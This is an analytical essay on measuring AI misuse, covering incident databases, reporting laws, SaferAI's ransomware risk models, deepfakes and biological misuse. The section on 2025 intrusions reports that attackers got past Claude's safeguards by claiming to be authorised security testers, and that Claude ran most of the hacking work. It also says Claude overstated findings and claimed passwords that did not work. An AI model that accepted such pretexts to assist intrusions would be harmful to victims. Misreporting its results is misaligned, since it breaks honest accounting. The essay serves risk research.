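Despite such warnings, readers often treat database counts as measurements. In 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this example in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* to argue for a more careful way to make such claims.

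Their method borrows from health agencies, which also work with late and incomplete reports. It makes three corrections:

1. **Delay.** If the database has 30 incidents for last month, and it usually has 60% of a month's incidents by this stage, the corrected count is 50.
2. **Exposure.** The analyst allows for how widely people use the technology, such as the number of miles that self-driving cars travel.
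3. **Attention.** The analyst uses Google searches to estimate how much of a rise comes from public interest.

For deepfakes, the last two corrections go into one equation:

expected incidents = exposure × e^(a + b × searches)

The model estimates a and b from past data. If a month has more incidents than the equation predicts, the excess suggests a rise in the underlying risk. Abraham and colleagues then look for lasting shifts in the excess and assign each period to a phase, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated".

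One test of the approach used self-driving cars, for which better records exist. California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. From January 2019 to February 2025, the monthly counts in the AI Incident Database had a correlation of only 0.123 with the collision reports. The two sources indicated the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That gives an agreement score of 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

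The correlation is low, but some of the mismatch is noise. The database averaged only about 0.6 self-driving incidents a month over its whole history. Even if it recorded a fixed share of collisions, counts this small would limit the correlation to about 0.4, assuming the true monthly rate varied by about 60% around its average. The two sources also record different things, since companies must report minor bumps that newspapers wouldn't cover. The database may therefore capture serious crashes better than the correlation suggests. Most kinds of AI misuse have no mandatory records to check the database against.

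The test also shows why it helps to know exposure, in this case miles driven. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the database barely changed, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that the cars became safer.

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025. They found a lasting increase in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The result held when they varied the model's settings, but each correction has a weakness that those checks couldn't detect:

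- The delay correction recovers incidents that enter the database late, but not those that never enter it.
- The measure of exposure is the number of GitHub users who had starred eight open-source deepfake programs, with each star losing half its weight every two years. Stars show interest among programmers. They don't show how many criminals use the programs, and they miss commercial services such as the one that cloned the finance director's voice.
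- The attention correction can remove a real increase. If thefts triple and alarmed people search for "deepfake" more often as a result, the model may attribute much of the rise to publicity.

Even the label for the period after March 2022 depended on judgement. The full six-phase scheme classed it as "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues called it "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk. A government would reach opposite conclusions about whether existing policy works depending on which label it used.

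Abraham and colleagues accept that the model can't determine a phase by itself, and propose that panels of experts decide. As a demonstration, they read the self-driving reports and identified when Waymo and Cruise brought their cars to California and when Cruise withdrew. This suggests that the text of incident reports can be more useful than the count, but the test wasn't blind because they had already analysed the collision records.

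*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates trends in harm and exposure separately, and gives no estimate when experts can't agree on a range or when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. In its example, 12 database entries for 2025 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm.

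### Dividing incidents by usage

Trout and colleagues, who include insurers and AI researchers, tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. Their usage index combines the numbers of users, messages and tokens (the units of text that models process) with business spending, which gets double weight.

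From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose to 3.77 times its starting level and the usage index to 19.26 times:

3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196

Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues checked this by recalculating the ratio with one or two series left out at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions, and the exception depended on company disclosures with missing data for 2023.

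This check shows that no single series produced the result, but it can't detect a bias that most of them share. If the share of incidents that become public had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level, the ratio would have fallen by the same amount with no improvement in safety. A drop that large is conceivable, because editors who add between 100 and 150 incidents a quarter can't keep pace with a nineteenfold rise in usage, and newspapers cover crimes less once they become routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect that greater media attention has on the database.

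The size of the fall also depends on the choice of series. Entries in the AI Incident Database fell by 91% relative to business spending, but the only comparison within one company showed a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's index of moderation activity and user notices rose 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the index fell by about 12% relative to messages. Better detection probably inflated the rise in the index, so the true fall may have been larger.

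For misuse, total usage is often the wrong denominator. Suppose honest use of AI grows twentyfold while the number of fraudsters and their thefts quadruple. Thefts per use would fall by about 80% because honest use grew faster. An AI developer could reasonably conclude that a smaller share of its traffic was criminal, but a bank would face four times as many thefts. For the bank, the number of payments or company finance offices would be a better denominator.

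The incident index also combines account bans, which mostly reflect attempts, with lawsuits, which allege harms, and entries from the database, which include both harms and near misses. Trout and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as directional. The result is reasonable evidence that usage is growing faster than recorded incidents, but it doesn't show whether AI-enabled crime is rising or falling.

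### What reporting laws will add

Laws could remove some of the filters by requiring companies to report incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework* found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed AI-specific reporting requirements. Wei and Heim also count China, where rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. The table compares the EU and US laws with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive.

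| Law | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |
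| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |
| NIS2 | Organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | Significant cybersecurity incidents; near misses if they choose |

These laws start at different times. EU countries had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024. Article 55 took effect in August 2025 and SB 53 in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows in 2027. Article 73 depends on the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were originally due in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models, which adds detail to Article 55, agree to reporting deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to property.

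None of these laws would reliably cover the voice-clone theft. A specialised cloning service is probably neither a high-risk system nor a general-purpose model with systemic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The $25.6 million loss from the deepfake video call would have to be almost forty times larger to meet the damage threshold. NIS2 protects network and information systems, which a deceptive phone call doesn't breach.

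For the same reason, NIS2 is less useful for near misses than its broad definition of them suggests. Article 30 lets organisations report them voluntarily, but a payment that the bank stops after a convincing call probably wouldn't count as a near miss under the directive.

The laws also do little to make incidents public. Reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and *A pragmatic classification framework* notes that the US laws don't require public disclosure either. Regulators may eventually hold good records of the most severe events, but such events should be very rare, so counts of them will be noisy. A jump in reports when a law takes effect would reflect a change in how likely incidents are to be detected.

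A reporting law can still reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a study that found complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% in US states that made companies report data breaches to the state attorney general. The details of such laws also matter. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies didn't report them even when the thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

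### Confidential reporting on the aviation model

Many people who want to collect reports of AI near misses use aviation as a model. Since 1975, pilots and other staff have been able to report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA can't use the reports to punish people, with some exceptions. Wei and Heim write that the system has received over two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had shown.

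The case for copying it is that the people who know most about a near miss often have reason to keep quiet. An employee who almost sent €200,000 to a thief may fear being fired, and an engineer whose safeguard failed may fear that their company will be sued. Removing the threat of punishment makes both more likely to explain what happened. Trout and colleagues recommend an anonymised voluntary system at NIST, the US standards institute, alongside mandatory disclosure of severe incidents.

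But the model has failed in the US railway industry, where only 23 of about 800 companies joined a similar Federal Railroad Administration programme, also run by NASA. Some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim expect similar difficulties with AI because developers compete fiercely and already withhold technical information. Aviation's other voluntary schemes also rely on trade unions, which AI companies mostly lack, and harms from general-purpose AI occur in many industries rather than one.

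Too much protection from punishment can also weaken enforcement. A company might report a weak safeguard and then use the report to avoid being punished for it, and a regulator that depends on companies' cooperation may become reluctant to act against them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest keeping systems for learning separate from systems for holding companies to account. A detailed account of how a fraud nearly worked can also help other fraudsters.

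Even a successful reporting system would not provide a base rate. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA says its reports can't be used to estimate the total frequency of events or a stable trend, because nobody knows what share of people report. The reports are better evidence of which barriers fail and why.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to estimate how many cases are missing. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists, so an analyst must be able to recognise the same event on both, which may be impossible once names, dates and amounts are removed. The body that receives the reports could compare them with bank records before removing those details, and publish only the size of each list and the number of cases on both.

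## Expert risk models built on attempt counts

Incident databases and reporting laws don't yet supply a rate of AI misuse, so anyone who needs a number has to combine sparse records with expert judgement. In December 2025 SaferAI published one of the first detailed efforts to do this for cybercrime, a set of nine models of AI-assisted attacks. Each model multiplies the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the probability of success and the harm per success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) starts with attackers who have no useful AI and then estimates how much AI raises each factor.

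### Nine kinds of attack

The attackers in the nine scenarios range from an amateur who alters invoices after a phishing email to state teams that sabotage power grids or steal weapons designs. Small groups that steal data or sell stolen logins fall in between, as do gangs of about ten people who overload websites or hold data to ransom.

The team chose common, realistic attacks for which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The nine scenarios therefore don't add up to total cybercrime and aren't a fair sample of it. The models suggest that the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine, but the team had already left out attacks for which they expected AI to be of little use.

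The figures without AI come mostly from police, security companies and news reports, and cover years before attackers widely used AI. To estimate the effect of AI, the team used two benchmarks, or standard tests of what a model can do. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws. Estimators judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They considered the best AI of October 2025 and a hypothetical AI that solves even the hardest tasks. The hypothetical AI is the more relevant case now that models have improved.

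The models assume that attackers can use the AI without restrictions and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions push the estimates up.

### From 700 affiliates to $102 million

The team published full workings for one scenario. A gang breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The gang is an "affiliate", meaning it gets its ransomware from a larger criminal operator and shares the proceeds.

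Nobody has a list of such gangs, so Murray and colleagues narrow down a rough total:

700 affiliates → 200 gangs of about ten people → 80 that target companies of this size → 32 that both steal and encrypt data → about 10 that get in through software flaws

The sources differ on some of these steps. To get from 80 to 32, the team relied on a report that about 41% of attacks involved a second form of extortion, but three security companies found data theft in 83% to 96% of cases. Using 83% would give 19 gangs instead of 10 and nearly double the final estimate, although the higher percentages include gangs that steal data without encrypting it. The team's range for the number of gangs is 1 to 40.

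An attack must then get through nine uncertain steps, starting with breaking in (60%), running malicious code (50%) and gaining administrator rights (70%):

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.064

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. The team also assumes a 30% chance that the victim pays a ransom averaging $550,000, which adds $165,000. With 200 attempts per gang each year, and the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the total is

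10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The table shows the most likely value of each factor, with the damage unrounded. Language models estimated the values for the case with AI. The bottom row is the product of the other rows.

| Factor | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
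| Success probability | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.815m | $0.915m | $0.947m |
| Yearly harm | $104m | $258m | $590m |

With the AI of October 2025, total attempts rise by 29% while harm rises about two and a half times, mainly because more attempts succeed. An analyst who tracked only attempts would miss most of the increase in harm. Attempts per actor was not the factor that changed most in any of the nine scenarios. The explanation generated by the language models was that more attacks would attract more police attention and require more infrastructure, but this is a judgement about criminals that nobody has confirmed by observation.

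Multiplying single values also hides the uncertainty. When the team drew each factor from its whole range 100,000 times, the total for the AI of October 2025 had a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion and a most likely value of $103 million. When factors are this uncertain and skewed, their most likely product can be far below the product of their most likely values, so the similarity between this $103 million and the $102 million above doesn't show that AI made no difference.

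Like any estimate built on past rates, these models can't account for a new kind of harm. If no novice hackers currently attack uranium plants, multiplying the current number of attempts by any increase still gives zero.

### Attempts or claimed successes

The figure of 200 attempts per gang looks like a count, but Murray and colleagues could not find usable data on failed attacks. They settled on 200 after making three indirect estimates:

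- **150, from staff time.** An average attempt takes about five person-days, and a gang of ten could realistically manage three a week.
- **350, from past successes.** Criminals seemed to complete three or four attacks per person each year. If about 10% of attempts succeed, that means 35 attempts per person.
- **400, from income.** A gang that wants one ransom a month needs 400 attempts a year if 10% succeed and 30% of those victims pay.

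The estimates of 350 and 400 attempts come from dividing the number of successes by a success probability. The model then multiplies attempts by a success probability. If the two probabilities were equal, they would cancel out and the number of attempts would add no information. But the team divided by 10% and multiplied by 6.4%, so the 35 successes used to estimate 350 attempts become 22.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. In the table, the success probability is 6.4% wherever the starting point is attempts, and the damage is always $815,000.

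| Starting point | Successes per gang per year | Yearly harm from ten gangs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 attempts (the team's choice) | 12.8 | $104 million |
| 150 attempts | 9.6 | $78 million |
| 350 attempts | 22 | $182 million |
| Claimed successes, if an affiliate is one person | 35 | $285 million |
| Claimed successes, if an affiliate is a gang of ten | 3.5 | $29 million |
| 493 million attempts worldwide | 105,000 | $860 billion |

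The last row uses a published total of ransomware attempts for 2022. That comes to about 450 attempts a day for each of the roughly 3,000 people the team assumes work as affiliates. The team rejected this as implausible, and suspects that such totals count every phishing email or scan. The 6.4% is the chance of success once a gang has found a vulnerable system and started to attack it, so it can't be applied to emails. A count of attempts is useful in a model like this only if the success probability starts from the same stage.

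The two rows based on claimed successes differ tenfold because the sources don't make clear how many people make up an affiliate. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims in four years, or about three victims per affiliate per year. The team defines an affiliate as a whole gang when it counts actors, but treats each LockBit affiliate as one person when it calculates successes. A gang's claims may also include invented victims or leave out those that paid quickly.

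Victim surveys leave the number of attacks uncertain, because they can imply far more than other sources record. The security company Sophos reported that 57% of small and medium-sized companies had suffered a ransomware attack in a year. If that rate held for all 360 million such companies worldwide, over 200 million would have been victims, though most are far smaller than the companies Sophos surveys. Another source recorded about 2,500 attacks worldwide in the first quarter of 2025.

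Ransom payments provide a better check. In the team's model, each gang collects about $2.1 million a year, or roughly $600 million across all 3,000 people. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis put worldwide ransom payments at $813 million in 2024. The same calculation gives about $1.7 billion if each gang has 35 successes and $170 million if it has 3.5, so the team's choice is more plausible than either extreme. The check is loose, because the 3,000 is a guess and larger companies pay larger ransoms. Even so, this record of completed harms is the best support for the model's attempt count.

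### What nine experts disagreed about

Human experts also estimated the effect of AI in this one scenario. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and level of AI, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by skilled forecasters and estimated again individually.

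The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage, than about the probability of each step. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. A step that already succeeds 60% of the time can improve by two thirds at most, whereas the number of gangs has no such limit.

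Another reason, suggested by the workshop, is that the quantities depend on what criminals choose to do. Some experts doubted that AI would bring in many new gangs, because the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is winning an operator's trust. LockBit, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new gangs to work without an operator, using old ransomware code that anyone can get. The experts agreed that AI could save a gang a lot of time on technical work, but disagreed about whether the gang would use that time to attack more companies and risk attracting the police.

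For a model that starts from attempts, this means that expert opinion is least reliable as a substitute for data at the first step. A good count of attempts, made at the right stage, would therefore be valuable, but it would still leave a lot of uncertainty, because small disagreements about probabilities multiply across the steps. If one expert's estimates are 10% above the group's on each of nine steps and another's are 10% below, their overall success probabilities differ sixfold. In the language models' estimates for the AI of October 2025, the overall success probability had a 90% range of 0.4% to 15%, a factor of 34, while the number of attempts per gang varied by a factor of only eight.

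The other eight scenarios rely on language models alone. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional roles, such as malware analyst, and asked for estimates in each. In the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's.

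In two scenarios, the language models' estimates implied that AI reduced the risk. Their stated reason was that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but the models had also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones, which lowers the average even if AI has no effect. Human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value.

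### What capability tests leave out

A benchmark score measures what an AI can do, which only partly determines how often criminals use it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a risk estimate also needs to cover whether attackers will adopt a capability and how much damage they could do with it. Adoption depends on whether the AI cuts costs, lets attackers reach more victims, is easy to use and helps them avoid detection.

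Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the example of adversarial images, which contain small, calculated changes that make an AI misidentify what they show. Researchers have published thousands of papers on these attacks since 2013, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using such an image to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

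Phishing is a less certain example. Language models could write fluent phishing emails by late 2022, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group recorded a sudden drop in attacks that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. This suggests that attackers lacked web addresses rather than well-written emails. However, the figures stop in 2024, and a count of attacks wouldn't show whether they had become more convincing.

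Swanda later worked on the SaferAI models, which add the missing factors but still use benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. The team used Cybench to estimate that effect on ransom negotiations because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an attacker could encrypt a victim's files. Murray and colleagues concede that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

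Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, separate the evidence into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. For voice-clone fraud, the questions would be:

1. Can the service produce a convincing copy of an executive's voice at all?
2. How reliably and cheaply does it do so, compared with a human mimic or older software?
3. Do fraudsters use it, who are they, and how often?

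Evidence from one stage can be misleading about the next. In a 2023 exercise, students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise made misuse plausible, but it didn't test whether a search engine would have helped as much, and later studies that made such comparisons had less clear results. Predictions can also be wrong about who will use a technology. In the 1980s, US analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but criminals ended up using encryption to hide.

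In terms of SaferAI's formula, performance tests help estimate the success probability, while observed use gives the number of actors and attempts. Passing the first two stages therefore doesn't establish a base rate. Observed use has limits too. Cases can go undetected, and Goldstein and Sastry warn that criminals who ignored one model may adopt the next, so a lack of observed use today is weak evidence about next year.

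### Forecasts without a score

SaferAI published its models without testing them against later events, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the numbers until someone has validated them. Their study compared each expert's uncertainty with the distance between that expert's estimates and the group's average, on the assumption that experts should give wider ranges when they are further from the group. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts did this much more consistently than others. This comparison measures only agreement among the nine experts, who could all be wrong.

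The ransomware estimate would be difficult to test directly. No official statistic covers ten-person gangs that break into small companies through web applications, and a range of $9 million to $1.7 billion would be hard to prove wrong. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say there is little data on harm directly linked to AI. They make an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks at least limits how high the rate could be.

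Expert forecasts in related fields have a mixed record. Goldstein and Sastry cite forecasts that greatly underestimated AI progress on a mathematics benchmark, and a review of about 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers. In most of those papers, fewer than half of the forecasts were right. These were not forecasts of crime, so they are a reason for caution rather than evidence that SaferAI's numbers are wrong.

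Forecasts of attempts, such as those of EPSS, are easier to score because the results are known within weeks. SaferAI could make its work easier to score by predicting quantities that somebody already counts, such as next year's total ransom payments or the number of victims that gangs claim. If it gave a 90% range for each of several dozen quantities, about nine in ten ranges should contain the actual figure. Controlled trials could test individual steps, for example by comparing how often security professionals break into a practice network with and without AI.

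## Past episodes: which count gave warning

Nobody made separate forecasts from harms, attempts and near misses before AI-enabled crime began to change. But reports from the time show what people knew, so we can work out roughly what a forecaster would have concluded from each count alone and compare that with what happened next.

### Computer intrusions run by AI

In February 2024 OpenAI closed the accounts of five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly asked its models to translate text, look up public information and fix code. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) says the models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for hacking. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) says Microsoft and OpenAI, which investigated the groups together,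 had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored. In January 2025 Google reported that groups from more than 20 countries had misused its Gemini chatbot, but it found no new techniques (summarized in TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*).

The table shows what each count would have suggested at that point.

| Count | What people knew in early 2025 | Forecast from that count alone |
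|---|---|---|
| Completed harms | No significant attacks | Little change |
| Attempts | Five groups, then groups from more than 20 countries, mostly doing routine tasks | More attackers using AI for routine tasks |
| Near misses | None in these reports, only refusals | No forecast possible |

Even the apparent rise in attempts is doubtful, because OpenAI counted groups on its own service and Google counted countries on another.

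None of the three forecasts would have prepared anyone for the rest of 2025. In August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, a programming agent that can run commands itself, to steal data and extort its owners. Claude helped decide how to break in, which data to take and how much to demand. In September, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had gone further, using Claude for 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

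The counts gave no warning partly because they described what people did with chatbots, while the change came from agents that could act. Outside experts whom OpenAI had asked to test GPT-4's hacking ability also found that it added little. Both findings could be correct for GPT-4 without showing what a later model with better tools could do.

The attempts included one hint, Microsoft's note that one of the Chinese groups had used a model for the kind of commands attackers run after breaking in. An analyst who sorted attempts by stage of attack would have noticed this, but it was one item among many and is much easier to see in hindsight.

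In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also published a formal forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The agency expected AI to help attackers mainly with deceiving people, and thought more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. Those predictions held up. It also expected that, over the next two years, AI would give most attackers minimal help with moving around inside a victim's network, and the least skilled attackers none. Claude did this work in both of the 2025 cases, so that part of the forecast was probably too low.

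### Did anything predict the spread?

By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working in every type of attacker it had investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. Free software such as PentAGI now provides much of what an attacker needs to set this up. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that Google had given a similar warning a day earlier.

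Anthropic had predicted this twice. In August 2025 it expected attacks like the extortion case to become more common, and in November it expected the espionage group's techniques to spread, with less experienced groups able to attempt large attacks. The number of harms gave little support for either prediction, because two operations in about three months suggest a rate of eight a year, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 29. The details were better evidence. One person had done the work of a team, and the espionage group had relied mostly on free, widely available hacking tools, so there was little to stop others from copying them.

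The details also showed which safeguard was weak. The criminal told Claude he was testing companies' security with their permission, and the espionage group told it much the same story.

These predictions deserve only modest credit. They gave no dates or numbers, so they would have been hard to prove wrong. Anthropic also judged whether they came true, using cases it had selected as notable. Google saw the same period differently. It reported in November 2025 that attackers had begun using AI-enabled malware in live operations, but in its review of late 2025 it had not yet seen state groups gain capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. The study of 832 banned accounts suggested a shift towards riskier use by March 2026, although better detection could explain some of that shift.

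A count of targets would have been a poor guide to the number of breaches, as the next table shows.

| Operation | Attackers | Targets | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, reported August 2025 | One criminal | Not given | Potentially at least 17 |
| Espionage, reported November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A "handful" |
| Political hacking, reported September 2026 | One French speaker | 42 | At least 14 |
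| Espionage, reported September 2026 | Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 | Three described |

If "a handful" means four, the success rates in the last three rows are about 13%, 33% and 6%. A forecaster who applied the Chinese state group's rate to the other two cases would have expected five or six breaches among the political hacker's 42 targets, less than half the actual number, and about seven for the group with the students. The targets ranged from major technology companies to political parties' websites, so the rates don't show whether AI attackers became more effective.

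Near misses might have helped more, but Anthropic published little about them. It did say that in the espionage campaign detected in September 2025, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. This slowed the attackers, and a better model could remove the problem even if their aims stayed the same. If Anthropic had also said how far each failed intrusion got and what stopped it, outsiders could have estimated how many would have succeeded with a more reliable model.

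This episode clearly shows escalation only in the sense that a new kind of attack appeared. It is unknown whether the number of intrusions rose, because selected cases can't show a rate. Some intrusions did a lot of damage, including one at a software company that exposed data from about 200 of its customers. But Anthropic cautions that a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches, so greater autonomy doesn't necessarily mean greater damage.

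### The deepfakes that people expected

Before the 2024 elections, many researchers and officials feared that faked videos of politicians would mislead voters on a large scale. The World Economic Forum ranked AI-driven misinformation as the leading global risk for the next two years. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) argues that this threat never arrived in the predicted form, while sexual imagery and voice-clone fraud grew. Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a 2024 election in the US, India, Indonesia, the UK or the EU.

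| Count | What people knew in early 2024 | Forecast from that count alone | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed harms | Fake pornography since 2017; a $25.6 million theft by video call | More sexual imagery and more fraud | Sexual imagery grew sharply; the evidence on fraud is weaker |
| Attempts | Fake political recordings in Slovakia, Indonesia and the US | Many more in later elections | More appeared, but nobody has a reliable count |
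| Near misses | Fakes that people exposed before they had any known effect | Sooner or later, one will change a result | No documented case involving video |

For deepfakes, completed harms gave the best warning. In late 2017, the Reddit user from whom the word "deepfake" comes posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces, and someone who looked only at harms would have expected more fake pornography. They might still have missed that the victims would change from celebrities to people in schools. In South Korea in 2024, fake sexual images affected more than 500 schools, and over 80% of the suspects whom police identified were minors.

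The election forecast didn't come from any of the three counts. Raza traces it to an influential law review article about threats to democracy and to early sets of test videos that mostly showed famous people or actors. Later researchers built on those test sets, which kept attention on the same threat.

### How good is the evidence?

The figures on sexual imagery are the strongest part of Raza's case. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, recorded 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Better detection probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since the share of videos the charity finds would have had to grow about 265-fold. Some of the rise may come from offenders switching from still images to video as the tools improved. That would make the video count grow faster than the total amount of abuse material.

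The evidence on voice-clone fraud is much weaker. Raza cites FBI reports for losses in the billions and a more than tenfold rise in complaints flagged as involving synthetic media. But the FBI first published an AI category in its figures for 2025, which put losses from all AI-related complaints at $893 million. The British figures don't show a boom either, since fraud by people posing as executives, police or banks fell between 2021 and 2025. Voice-clone fraud has caused some large losses, but these sources don't establish how fast it is growing.

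Raza's comparison also holds political deepfakes to a higher standard. A political deepfake counts as a serious harm only if it changed an election, whereas a sexual video or fraud complaint counts by itself. Such an effect is very hard to prove, because a fake could sway thousands of votes without anyone being able to document it. In Slovakia, a fake recording of a party leader spread in September 2023, during the legal media silence before the vote, and its effect remains disputed. Raza leaves it out of the comparison because it was audio.

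The gap looks smaller on a simple count of incidents. The AI Incident Database's additions for May to July 2026 included almost as many influence operations as scams, although many of them came from a search of one country's news.

Anthropic's records support Raza on a different point, that producing political material is much easier than influencing people with it. A French advertising company used Claude to help run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little response. A forecast based on the number of articles would have greatly overestimated their influence. The material was mainly written articles, though, and Anthropic shut the operation down before it could build an audience.

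Raza uses research papers as evidence of what experts prepared for. Of 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake, 276, or 71%, dealt with faces in the "public-figure" category. This category includes test videos of paid actors, and researchers often use whichever data is easiest to get, so the figure doesn't mean that 71% of researchers expected an election disaster. Raza sorted the papers by keyword and didn't check a sample by hand. Even if every low-confidence label wrongly favoured the argument, about half of the papers would still fall into this category.

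Preparation may also have prevented some of the predicted harm. Raza thinks this unlikely, because journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed most of the fakes, and there is little evidence that detection software helped. That is a good reason to doubt that the software prevented a disaster, but Raza's evidence doesn't rule out that years of warnings made journalists and voters more suspicious.

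### Biological misuse, with no known harm

As of early December 2026, no publicly known case of AI-assisted biological misuse has hurt anyone. Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. None of the five involved a reported injury or release. CBS News covered the announcement in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

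It isn't clear that any of the five was an attempt, because Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm. The same research could lead to a treatment or a weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that in one case involving a military institute, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the work into a weapon. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial, and most were ordinary civilian science.

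A forecaster who looked only at harms would count zero, which is weak evidence that the danger is small. By the rule of three, the roughly four years without an event since chatbots came into wide use are compatible with a rate of up to 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. That limit assumes the risk stayed constant. Anthropic says its tests clearly ruled out meaningful help to skilled users from its 2025 models, but that it can no longer say so with confidence about its newest ones. If only the past six months are relevant, the upper limit rises to six events a year. A forecaster can reject that figure because biological attacks were very rare before AI, but doing so relies on that longer history rather than on the recent count of harms.

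Counting attempts doesn't solve the problem. If all five cases were independent attempts and all failed, the chance of success could still be as high as 45%. If none was a real attempt, the five cases provide no evidence about the chance of success.

A record of zero is even less informative about expected harm. Suppose, for illustration, that an event that would kill a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, but there is a 99.6% chance that the event won't happen in four years.

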